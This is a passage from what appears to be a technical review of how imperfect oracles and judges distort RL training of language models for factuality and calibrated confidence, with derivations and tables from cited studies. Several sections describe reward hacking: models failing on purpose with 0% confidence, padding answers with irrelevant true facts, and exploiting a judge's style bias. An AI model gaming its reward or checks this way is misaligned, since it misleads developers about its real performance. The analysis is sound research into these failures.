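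VeriScore both labelled the training data and graded the results, which favors calibration-aware generation over Binary RAR. This overlap doesn't explain the lead over the graded reward, since the model trained with that reward also learned from VeriScore's verdicts. The combined score gives refusals 0, which penalizes abstention heavily, so Kalai and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks applies here too. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain fell from 65.6 to 30.2.

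The retest is hard to reconcile with the original Binary RAR results. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the share of supported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies rose from 24% to 54%, while Luo and colleagues found that it went from 31% to 30%. Differences in grading can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Differences in training are a more likely cause, since the KL weight alone determined whether one of the original models stayed informative, and researchers usually tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Until a third group repeats the experiment, I'd treat the 40% reduction in false claims as what Binary RAR can achieve with careful tuning, rather than what a developer should expect on a first attempt.

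## How oracle errors enter a model's trained confidence

A hallucination penalty teaches a model to leave out doubtful claims. Developers can instead let the model keep these claims and train it to state how likely each one is to be true, so that readers can decide what to rely on. This training compares the stated probabilities with the oracle's labels, so if the oracle makes mistakes, the model learns to state the probability that the oracle will accept a claim, which can be much higher or lower than the probability that the claim is true.

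### Rewarding an honest probability

In confidence training, the model writes a claim or an answer followed by a number c between 0 and 1. The oracle then returns a label z, which is 1 if it accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it. The usual reward is either the Brier score from the first section, with its sign reversed, or a logarithmic rule:

Brier reward = −(c − z)²

Logarithmic reward = z ln c + (1 − z) ln(1 − c)

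| Stated confidence | Brier, accepted | Brier, rejected | Log, accepted | Log, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Both rules have the same best answer, though. If s is the chance that the label is 1, the expected Brier reward is

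−s(1 − c)² − (1 − s)c² = −(c − s)² − s(1 − s)

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the reward is highest at c = s, which makes the rule proper. The calculation uses only the label, so it gives an accurate probability of truth only if the label is reliable.

The method works well with reliable labels. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied a Brier score to the probabilities that a model assigns to each number from 0 to 100 when it states its confidence. They trained on questions that require combining several facts and have stored answers. On new questions of the same kind, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Averaged over five datasets, including ones on mathematics and common misconceptions, it fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

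### Rewards that don't encourage deliberate failure

A model that chooses its own answers can earn a perfect score under either rule by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each rule alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

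Adding a point for a correct answer removes this incentive, provided the confidence term isn't too large:

r = z − k(c − z)²

With k = 1, a model that states c = s has an expected reward of s², so a better answer always raises the expected reward. With k = 2, the expected reward is s(2s − 1), which is negative when s is below one half. Failing on purpose with 0% confidence gives a reward of 0, so the model scores higher by giving up on hard questions.

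Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this on a set of factual questions from which they had removed some of the source texts:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% |

They also proved that honesty and effort are both optimal under a general condition. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The condition is met if f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence level, this common value is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches 0. The k = 1 reward meets the condition, with a common value of −2.

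The same reward follows from the abstention thresholds in the previous section. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues began by giving a model a random threshold t with each question and penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t). This failed because the model barely adjusted its refusals to the threshold and refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

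They then had the model state its confidence instead, and computed what would happen at every possible threshold. On a rescaled version of the reward, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The model counts as answering when t is below c and as abstaining when t is above it. Averaging over all thresholds gives

r = c(2z − 1) + ∫ from c to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = 2cz − c²

This equals z − (c − z)², the k = 1 reward. A model that states calibrated probabilities can serve users with different tolerances for error, because each user can apply their own cut-off to the same number. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic reward instead.

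Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models from 2025, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This suggests that a model can learn calibration in a subject that has a dependable checker and apply it in one that doesn't. If this holds for subjects further from the training data, it would be a useful way to avoid factual oracles.

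In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward directly on factual questions. After training, ECE had fallen from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy had risen slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident, which the paper defines as wrong answers with confidence above 70%, had fallen from 88.6% to 3.9%.

### Confidence for each sentence of a long answer

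For long answers, the labels have to come from a factuality oracle. In *LoVeC* (Long-form Verbalized Confidence), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The method rewards the model for giving a false sentence a low score, but doesn't penalize it for writing the false sentence.

A judge reads each sentence alongside search results or a Wikipedia page and grades its accuracy from 0 to 10. With the grade f and the confidence c both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is the average over sentences of

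1 + [f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)]/R

multiplied by a scaling factor, where R is a constant. For a sentence with a known grade, the best confidence is the grade itself. If similar sentences receive different grades, it is their average.

The code differs a little from this formula. It raises the size of the reward to the power 1.5 and adds a small bonus for accurate sentences. With yes-or-no labels, if a sentence has a 90% chance of being accurate, the exponent would move the best confidence to report from 90% to about 92%, which rounds to the same score out of 10.

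Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 6,300 topics from real chatbot conversations, each with up to ten Google results as evidence. They compared GRPO, which used the reward above, with DPO. For DPO, they paired two copies of the same answer, one with the judge's grades and one with different, randomly chosen grades, and marked the first as preferred. In theory, DPO on these pairs favors the judge's most likely grade, while GRPO favors the average grade.

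The table shows how well Llama-3-8B rated the sentences of fixed answers. The first three columns of numbers give a version of ECE for graded labels, in percentage points. The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the judge's grades, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Chatbot topics | Biographies | PopQA topics | Rank correlation |
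| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 6.0 | 24.1 | 23.7 | 5.1 |
| Agreement among samples | 21.5 | 29.5 | 23.2 | 61.0 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 2.5 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 61.5 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 5.0 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 63.0 |

The trained models ranked sentences only slightly better than a method that compares repeated samples, but their scores were much closer to the judge's grades. They were also about 20 times faster because they didn't need the extra samples. The untrained model's scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones on chatbot topics, even though its 6.0 there looks good.

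Training hardly changed the answers themselves. The average factuality grade on chatbot topics was 0.72 before training and 0.73 or 0.74 after. Readers therefore received about as many false statements as before, but with better warnings.

The scoring rule affected calibration. For fixed answers on chatbot topics, the logarithmic reward gave an ECE of 2.5, compared with 8.7 for squared error and 10.8 for absolute error. Squared error is also a proper rule, so its worse result probably reflects how quickly training approaches the best-scoring confidence. Absolute error isn't proper, because with yes-or-no labels it favors stating 100% whenever acceptance is more likely than rejection.

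### When the model's own checks replace GPT-4o's

GPT-4o supplied the grades for DPO. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a frozen copy of Llama-3-8B, the model they were training, and gave the copy the same search results. These are the results on chatbot topics, with all values multiplied by 100:

| Source of DPO labels | ECE, fixed answers | Brier score | Rank correlation | ECE, model's own answers |
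| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with evidence | 5.0 | 6.0 | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B with evidence | 9.8 | 7.2 | 58.0 | 7.8 |

The weaker judge nearly doubled the calibration error on fixed answers but hardly affected the ranking. The trained confidence was still much better calibrated than agreement among samples. GRPO used the frozen copy's labels from the start, because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much. It had the lowest ECE on fixed answers, 2.5, but its ECE on the model's own answers was 8.2, slightly worse than with either version of DPO. A small judge with good evidence can therefore be enough to train useful confidence.

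The test can't show whether either judge was too generous. Zhang and colleagues measured all the models against GPT-4o's grades, which favors the model that learned from those grades. They also had two people grade 312 sentences, and GPT-4o's rank correlation with their average was 0.88. But consistent inflation doesn't affect a rank correlation. A judge that moved every grade halfway toward 10, turning a 2 into a 6 and an 8 into a 9, would have a perfect rank correlation and would train a model to be severely overconfident. Measuring the inflation requires the judge's error rates.

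### What an imperfect oracle teaches

The invented oracle from the first section accepts 30% of false claims (a = 0.30) and rejects 10% of true ones (b = 0.10). If it checks 100 claims that each have a 20% chance of being true, about 20 will be true. It will accept about 18 of those and about 24 of the 80 false ones, or 42 in total. A model trained on its verdicts therefore does best to state 42% confidence in each claim.

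In general, if p is the chance that a claim is true, given everything the model can tell about it, the oracle accepts the claim with probability

c = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability that the oracle will label its answer 1, so training favors that confidence. Plotted against the probability that the answer is actually correct, this confidence has a slope equal to Youden's J, the oracle's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

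The mathematics comes from research on classifiers that learn from corrupted labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a version with error rates that vary by input, and credits the constant-rate version to Natarajan and colleagues (2013) and Menon and colleagues (2015). Applying the mathematics to a language model's stated confidence only requires working out the best confidence to report from the label's probability.

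The next table applies the formula to this oracle and to a weaker judge that accepts half of all false claims and rejects a fifth of true ones. Both sets of error rates are hypothetical.

| Chance the claim is true | Confidence taught, a = 0.30, b = 0.10 | Confidence taught, a = 0.50, b = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 50% |
| 20% | 42% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 84% | 77% |
| 100% | 90% | 80% |

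Oracle errors raise a model's confidence in doubtful claims and lower it in well-founded ones. The difference between the taught confidence and the true chance p is a(1 − p) − bp, which is zero only at p = a/(a + b). That point is 75% for the first oracle and about 71% for the weaker one. The distortion is largest for claims that are unlikely to be true, where a warning matters most. A model that has learned perfectly from the weaker oracle gives 56% confidence to a claim with a 20% chance of being true.

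The model earns less reward when it states its confidence honestly. When p is 20%, the first oracle's labels give an average Brier penalty of 0.292 for stating 20% and 0.244 for stating 42%. More training or more data brings the model's stated confidence closer to the inflated number, because that number minimizes the average penalty under the oracle's labels.

Evaluating a model with the oracle that trained it would hide the distortion. Suppose a third of the claims have a 20% chance of being true, a third 50% and a third 90%. A model that has learned perfectly from the first oracle has a true ECE of 0.13, and one that has learned from the weaker judge has a true ECE of 0.21. Both have an ECE of 0 when measured against the labels they were trained on.

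Constant error rates preserve the ranking as long as J is positive, because the taught confidence still rises with p. If developers have enough gold labels to estimate a and b, they can invert the formula to recover p. But the errors narrow the usable range. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores run from 3 to 9 with the first oracle and only from 5 to 8 with the weaker judge.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that, even with accurate labels, models trained to state their confidence as a number concentrated on a handful of values and often gave right and wrong answers the same score. The paper's method avoids this by computing a continuous confidence score from the relative probability of two reserved words. But if the labels come from an imperfect oracle, that score still converges on the chance that the oracle accepts the answer.

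A different scoring rule wouldn't correct the inflation either. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed a range of proper rules that penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and their models became more or less confident roughly as intended. These rules affect what happens when a model can't reach the best report, which is still the chance that the label is 1.

### How abstention thresholds shift

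Confidence often decides whether a model answers at all. If a developer sets a threshold of t, the model should answer when p is above t. After training on an imperfect oracle, it answers when a + (1 − a − b)p is above t, which means when

p > (t − a)/(1 − a − b)

| Intended threshold | Actual threshold, a = 0.30, b = 0.10 | Actual threshold, a = 0.50, b = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | Answers everything |
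| 75% | 75% | 83% |
| 90% | Never answers | Never answers |

The same oracle can make a model answer too readily at one confidence threshold and not at all at another. With an intended threshold of 50%, the first model will give answers that are wrong almost two thirds of the time. With a threshold of 90%, it won't answer even when it is certain to be right, because its confidence never rises above 90%. A developer who noticed only that the model wasn't answering might lower the threshold and let in many more false answers than expected.

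The shift also occurs when the model never states a number. The previous section described a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, with a threshold of t = λ/(1 + λ). The oracle's verdict determines the reward for an answer, so the actual thresholds are those in the table.

Suppose λ is 1 and an answer has a 40% chance of being right. With perfect labels, answering loses 0.20 points on average, so the model should abstain. The first oracle accepts such answers 54% of the time, so the average reward becomes +0.08 and training favors answering. Now suppose λ is 9 and the answer has a 95% chance of being right. With perfect labels, answering gains 0.50 points on average, but the oracle's mistakes turn this into a loss of 0.30, so training favors "I don't know".

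Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in each question doesn't avoid this problem, because the oracle's verdicts reward a different threshold from the one the instruction sets.

### Why the group average doesn't cancel the error

GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt, which might seem to remove an oracle's general leniency. For a plain accuracy reward, it does. Suppose two of eight answers are true and the reward is 1 for every answer the oracle accepts. These are the average differences from the group mean:

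| Oracle | True answer | False answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| a = 0.30, b = 0.10 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| a = 0.50, b = 0.20 | +0.225 | −0.075 |

Every reward in the group contains the same baseline a, so subtracting the group mean removes it. If q is the share of true answers in the group, the result is J(1 − q) for a true answer and −Jq for a false one. The false-positive rate therefore matters only through J.

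Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion by modeling a full GRPO training run. Noise slows improvement but doesn't reverse it while J is positive, and a negative J drives the policy toward wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi add that GRPO amplifies whatever the oracle accepts, including false positives. Both can be true because an oracle whose J is positive on average can still favor particular false answers.

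Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't correct the oracle's effect on confidence. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and half the samples state 20% while the other half state 42%. Under the first oracle, their average Brier rewards are −0.292 and −0.244. Subtracting the mean leaves −0.024 for the honest report and +0.024 for the inflated one. The subtraction shifts every reward by the same amount, so it can't change which report scores best, which depends on a.

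It doesn't help with abstention either, because the oracle's leniency raises the reward for answering, while "I don't know" earns a fixed reward that doesn't depend on the oracle. For the answer with a 40% chance of being right, with λ = 1 and half the samples in the group abstaining, answers average −0.10 relative to the group and abstentions +0.10 under perfect labels. With the first oracle, answers average +0.04 and abstentions −0.04.

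Two oracles that are equally good for accuracy training can therefore train a model to make opposite errors in confidence. In the earlier example of a judge that finds no evidence for 20% of claims, J was 0.58 whether the developer accepted or rejected those claims. Accepting them gave a = 0.31 and b = 0.11, while rejecting them swapped the two values. For a claim with a 50% chance of being true, the accepting version trains the model toward 60% confidence and the rejecting version toward 40%.

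Some developers make the group's average accuracy the target for confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* because a single yes-or-no label is a noisy guide to a probability. They also showed that training an overconfident model for both accuracy and calibration pulls its parameters in conflicting directions, so they rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. On five sets of maths problems, Qwen3-8B's average ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and the model remained as accurate as with ordinary GRPO.

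Averaging makes the target less variable but doesn't remove an oracle's bias. If two of eight answers are true, the first oracle accepts 3.6 of the eight on average, so the target is centered on 45% instead of 25%. A larger group with the same share of true answers would bring the target closer to 45%.

Leaving confidence out of the reward doesn't prevent overconfidence. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO on mathematics raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to more than 0.98 and made its overconfidence worse, even though the labels were accurate.

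### When the oracle shares the model's misconceptions

So far, we have assumed that the oracle is equally likely to accept any false claim. But a judge that shares the policy's misconceptions is more likely to accept those than other false claims. The formula still holds if we use the values of a and b for the kind of claim in question.

Suppose a quarter of the false claims are misconceptions that the judge shares, and it accepts 90% of them. It accepts 10% of the other false claims, so its overall false-positive rate is still 0.30. It rejects 10% of true claims of either kind.

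| Kind of claim | Chance it is true | Confidence taught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful, no shared misconception | 20% | 26% |
| Doubtful, shared misconception | 20% | 90% |
| Well founded, no shared misconception | 90% | 82% |

Confidence in the two kinds of doubtful claim is still inflated by 22 points on average, but nearly all of the inflation now falls on the shared misconceptions. The model becomes more confident in them than in claims that are 90% likely to be true, so its confidence no longer ranks claims correctly. A correction based on the average error rates would raise the 90% to 100%.

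The value is extreme because J is 0 for this kind of claim. The judge accepts true and false claims equally often, so its labels contain no information about which are true. The 2016 paper on corrupted labels excludes such cases because no method can recover the true probability from the labels alone.

This can happen without the policy detecting its own misconception, as long as it learns some feature that predicts acceptance, such as a familiar association between a name and a nationality. If it can't distinguish the two kinds of doubtful claim, it will state the same 42% for both. A policy that predicts its judge better can therefore be more confidently wrong on the claims its judge gets wrong.

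A self-consistency oracle bases its labels only on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives the same wrong birthplace in 95% of its samples. If the training target is the share of samples that agree, the model learns to state 95% confidence in that birthplace. If the label is whether the answer matches the majority, the model learns to state nearly 100%, because that birthplace is almost always the majority answer. In both cases, the stated confidence is the model's chance of agreeing with itself, and it would be the same if the birthplace were correct.

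Majority labels overstate confidence even when agreement predicts correctness well. If answers that a model gives 60% of the time are right 60% of the time, the share of agreeing samples is a calibrated target. But with 64 samples and no other answer nearly as common, the 60% answer nearly always wins the vote, so training on the majority label makes the model almost completely confident in it. Developers who have to rely on agreement should therefore use the share of agreeing samples as the training target instead of the majority label.

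### How much of this has been tested on language models

Experiments by Li and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Tan, Lin and colleagues support the claim that proper scoring rules improve calibration when labels are accurate. All of them used questions with stored answers or dependable checkers. They also show that models only approximately learn to give the report that is best in theory. Li and colleagues' method, for example, lowered the average ECE of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.38 to 0.29, so part of a real model's error will come from incomplete learning.

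There is some evidence, including LoVeC's self-labelling test, that poorer labels produce poorer confidence. Li and colleagues also compared their use of stored answers with two earlier methods, one that took its training targets from agreement among samples and one that relied on a model's judgement. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average ECE was 0.11 with stored answers, 0.25 with agreement and 0.24 with the model's judgement. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 0.29 with stored answers and 0.34 with each of the other methods. The methods differ in more than their labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of label errors.

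Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B for 750 updates, rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). This is weak evidence that bad labels don't damage confidence everywhere. It doesn't contradict the formula, because Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer options instead of a stated confidence, and the reward didn't include a proper scoring rule.

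Evidence from programming suggests that developers can easily overlook the properties of a judge that matter for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that score attempts at software tasks. Using either model to choose the best of several attempts improved results by about the same amount, 4.7% and 4.5%. But one was better at separating successful attempts from failures, with an AUROC 0.095 higher, and had about a third of the other's calibration error. Training went smoothly with that judge and collapsed with the other.

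Those judges return a score between 0 and 1, as LoVeC's do after rescaling. A policy whose confidence is trained on such scores learns their average, so errors in the judge's calibration carry over to the policy. If only 60% of the claims that a judge scores at 0.9 are true, the policy learns to state 90% confidence in them.

None of these studies tests the formula. Tan, Lin and colleagues warn that noise in evaluation "may seep into confidence estimates", but they don't measure this effect. The shifted thresholds, the failure of the group average to cancel *a*, and the concentration of false confidence on shared misconceptions are also derived rather than tested.

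Researchers could easily test the formula directly on factual questions with stored answers. They would change 30% of the "wrong" labels to "right" and 10% of the "right" labels to "wrong", then train a model with the k = 1 reward. If the formula holds, the model's stated confidence should stay between about 30% and 90%, and should be about 60% for answers that are right half the time. Concentrating the same number of changed labels on one recognizable type of question would show whether the model becomes confidently wrong on that type. A real oracle's error rates could also change as the policy learns, which a test with fixed rates would not cover.

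## Oracle errors that training learns to exploit

The formulas in the previous section treat an oracle's error rates as fixed. These rates can change during training because the policy keeps changing what it writes, and training reinforces any change that raises the reward, whether or not it improves the answers.

### Escapes in factuality training

A model can increase its reward for factual precision by making fewer claims or by padding its answers with true statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw both problems. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

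The facts here were true and the checker judged them correctly, but the reward measured the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a separate problem from wrong verdicts because a more accurate judge doesn't fix it.

Chen and colleagues designed a reward with three parts:

r = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μP

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the checker marks as supported. P is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

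- **Precision, F/(T + 1).** The extra 1 avoids division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. One true claim on its own scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.
- **Detail, λ ln(1 + F).** This term pays for additional true claims, with diminishing returns. Doubling their number adds about 0.007 when λ is 0.01 and 0.07 when λ is 0.1.
- **Relevance, μP.** This term works against padding. With μ at 0.1, it is worth as much as 10 points of precision, so an irrelevant answer can still win if its precision is higher by more than that.

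They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the most accurate of ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000 prompts. The table compares the original model with the final one. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the final model's answer.

| Benchmark | Precision, before → after | True claims per answer, before → after | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
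| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory (hard) | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench (hard) | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% |

The hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points, 10.9 of them from fine-tuning alone, and the number of true claims rose by 23%. Following fine-tuning with DPO instead of GRPO gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8% of the time. Accuracy and detail improved most on Factory, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Factory is also the only benchmark on which GPT-4o preferred the original model, so some of the extra facts there may have been irrelevant.

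Chen and colleagues then changed the reward one term at a time:

| Reward | Precision | True claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail scores best on the checker's measures and worst on GPT-4o's. Its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant. The main results come from the reward in the third row, which leaves out the detail term. Precision alone didn't reduce the number of true claims in this comparison, so the table supports the worry about irrelevance better than the worry about short answers. The model that had only been fine-tuned did lose detail, making 17.5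 true claims per answer.

No human raters checked these results, and in the retest described earlier, Luo and colleagues found almost no gain in precision from the same kind of reward.

Besides the vaguer answers and fewer checkable figures described in earlier sections, a policy could switch to claims too obscure to check. A contradiction check would reward this, because it accepts any claim that no document mentions. None of the training experiments described so far measured this shift. A simple test would be to count, before and after training, the claims for which the search finds no evidence.

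### Three kinds of wrong verdict

The policy can influence some wrong verdicts more than others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on some other property of the answer. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

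| Kind of error | Example in fact-checking | What the policy can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | A judge's verdict on the same claim varies from one reading to the next | Nothing, because the errors average out |
| Systematic, out of reach | The checker confuses a chemist with a namesake and accepts a prize she never won | At most one wrong fact |
| Exploitable | The judge is more likely to accept false claims written in a certain style | A habit that raises the reward on many questions |

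To compare these kinds of error, researchers need an exact checker as well as the faulty one, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Researchers have done little to test how well these studies' results carry over to claims in long factual answers.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues calculate that with random errors and a J of 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect oracle. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping some of the verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. These are the results after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs:

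| False-positive rate (a) | False-negative rate (b) | J | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever J was positive, and it unlearned almost everything when J was slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one.

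At a J of 0.3, false positives reduced the gains from training more than false negatives did. GRPO's original version divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so in Rad and colleagues' formula the speed of learning depends on J divided by that deviation. At the model's starting accuracy, the formula gives about half the error-free speed with false negatives alone and about a quarter with false positives alone. The observed gains were 40% and 23% of the error-free gain, respectively. If a model is usually right, the same formula implies that false negatives slow learning more. An oracle that accepts too many wrong answers should therefore slow learning most on subjects where the model is usually wrong.

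Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python tasks and tested it on 90 others. For each question, they flipped the verdicts on the whole group of answers with some probability (the noise rate). The score stayed within 1 point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. With so few test problems, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper claims no general threshold.

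Flipping every verdict in a group is a mild form of noise because it reverses the direction of one update but otherwise preserves the comparison between answers. At a 20% noise rate, four updates go in the right direction for each one that goes in the wrong direction, which leaves 60% of the signal. Flipping the verdicts on individual answers scrambles the comparison within the group. At a 10% noise rate, whole-group flips lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while individual flips lowered it to 0.864. A judge that misreads separate answers is closer to the individual case.

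Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. Results from Qwen models need particular caution, because in another study rewards unrelated to correctness raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Researchers still disagree about why, but such a model can improve almost regardless of what the oracle accepts.

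### Systematic errors out of the policy's reach

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that recur every time but offer little to exploit. The standard tests for a set of Python tasks, about three per task, accept some wrong programs. A newer, stricter test suite has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks, using the standard tests as the reward in one version and the newer tests in the other. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

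The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two versions finished only 0.2 points apart. Zhang's preregistered analysis puts the likely upper limit on that difference at 0.75 points. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang trained for twice as long. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests. Two other small models gave similar results. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find more to exploit.

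A wrong answer key does more harm. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the correct answers to maths problems with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced itself. Earlier work had found that models learned well from such data, but Zhu and Kang got worse results after they rechecked the labels and removed those that were actually correct. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Training on entirely wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

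The model earned these rewards easily because the labels matched errors it already made. Training on these labels also reduced the number of problems it could solve when allowed several attempts at each.

In both experiments the same errors recurred throughout training, but they affected correct answers differently. Weak tests accept some wrong programs but still accept the correct ones, so J is usually positive for an affected task. A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one, so J is negative for that question if the model ever gives that wrong answer.

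A factuality oracle can accept false claims with or without rejecting true ones. A checker that confuses a chemist with her namesake may accept the namesake's prizes as hers, but it doesn't reject her real ones. A checker that relies on an outdated page about a government accepts the previous minister's name and rejects the current one's. The second error is likely to do more damage because it trains the policy to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

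### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner and colleagues' paper and Zhu and Kang's have titles that seem to contradict each other. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the different kinds of noise in the two studies. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so the errors largely averaged out. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed the same and rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

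This explains why completely wrong labels do lasting damage, but it doesn't explain all the results. At a rate of 10%, Zhu and Kang's fixed errors lowered performance by 1.5 points, while flipping individual verdicts at random lowered the performance of Plesner and colleagues' model by 2 to 4 points, depending on when they measured it. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a flipped verdict is always wrong. With a wrong label, most wrong answers still correctly get no reward, as in the majority-vote example earlier. The tasks and models also differed.

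Errors by human annotators can also weaken training. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 examples from a popular dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models trained on the original version scored 5% to 12% lower than those trained on the corrected one. An oracle with errors can thus still improve a model, but by much less than better labels would.

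### How exploitable errors cause plateaus and collapse

Suppose a judge accepts every answer written in a certain style, and judges all other answers correctly. A policy writes eight answers to a question:

| | Answers | Correct | Accepted | Average reward relative to the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the style | 4 | 1 | 4 | +0.25 |
| Not in the style | 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.25 |

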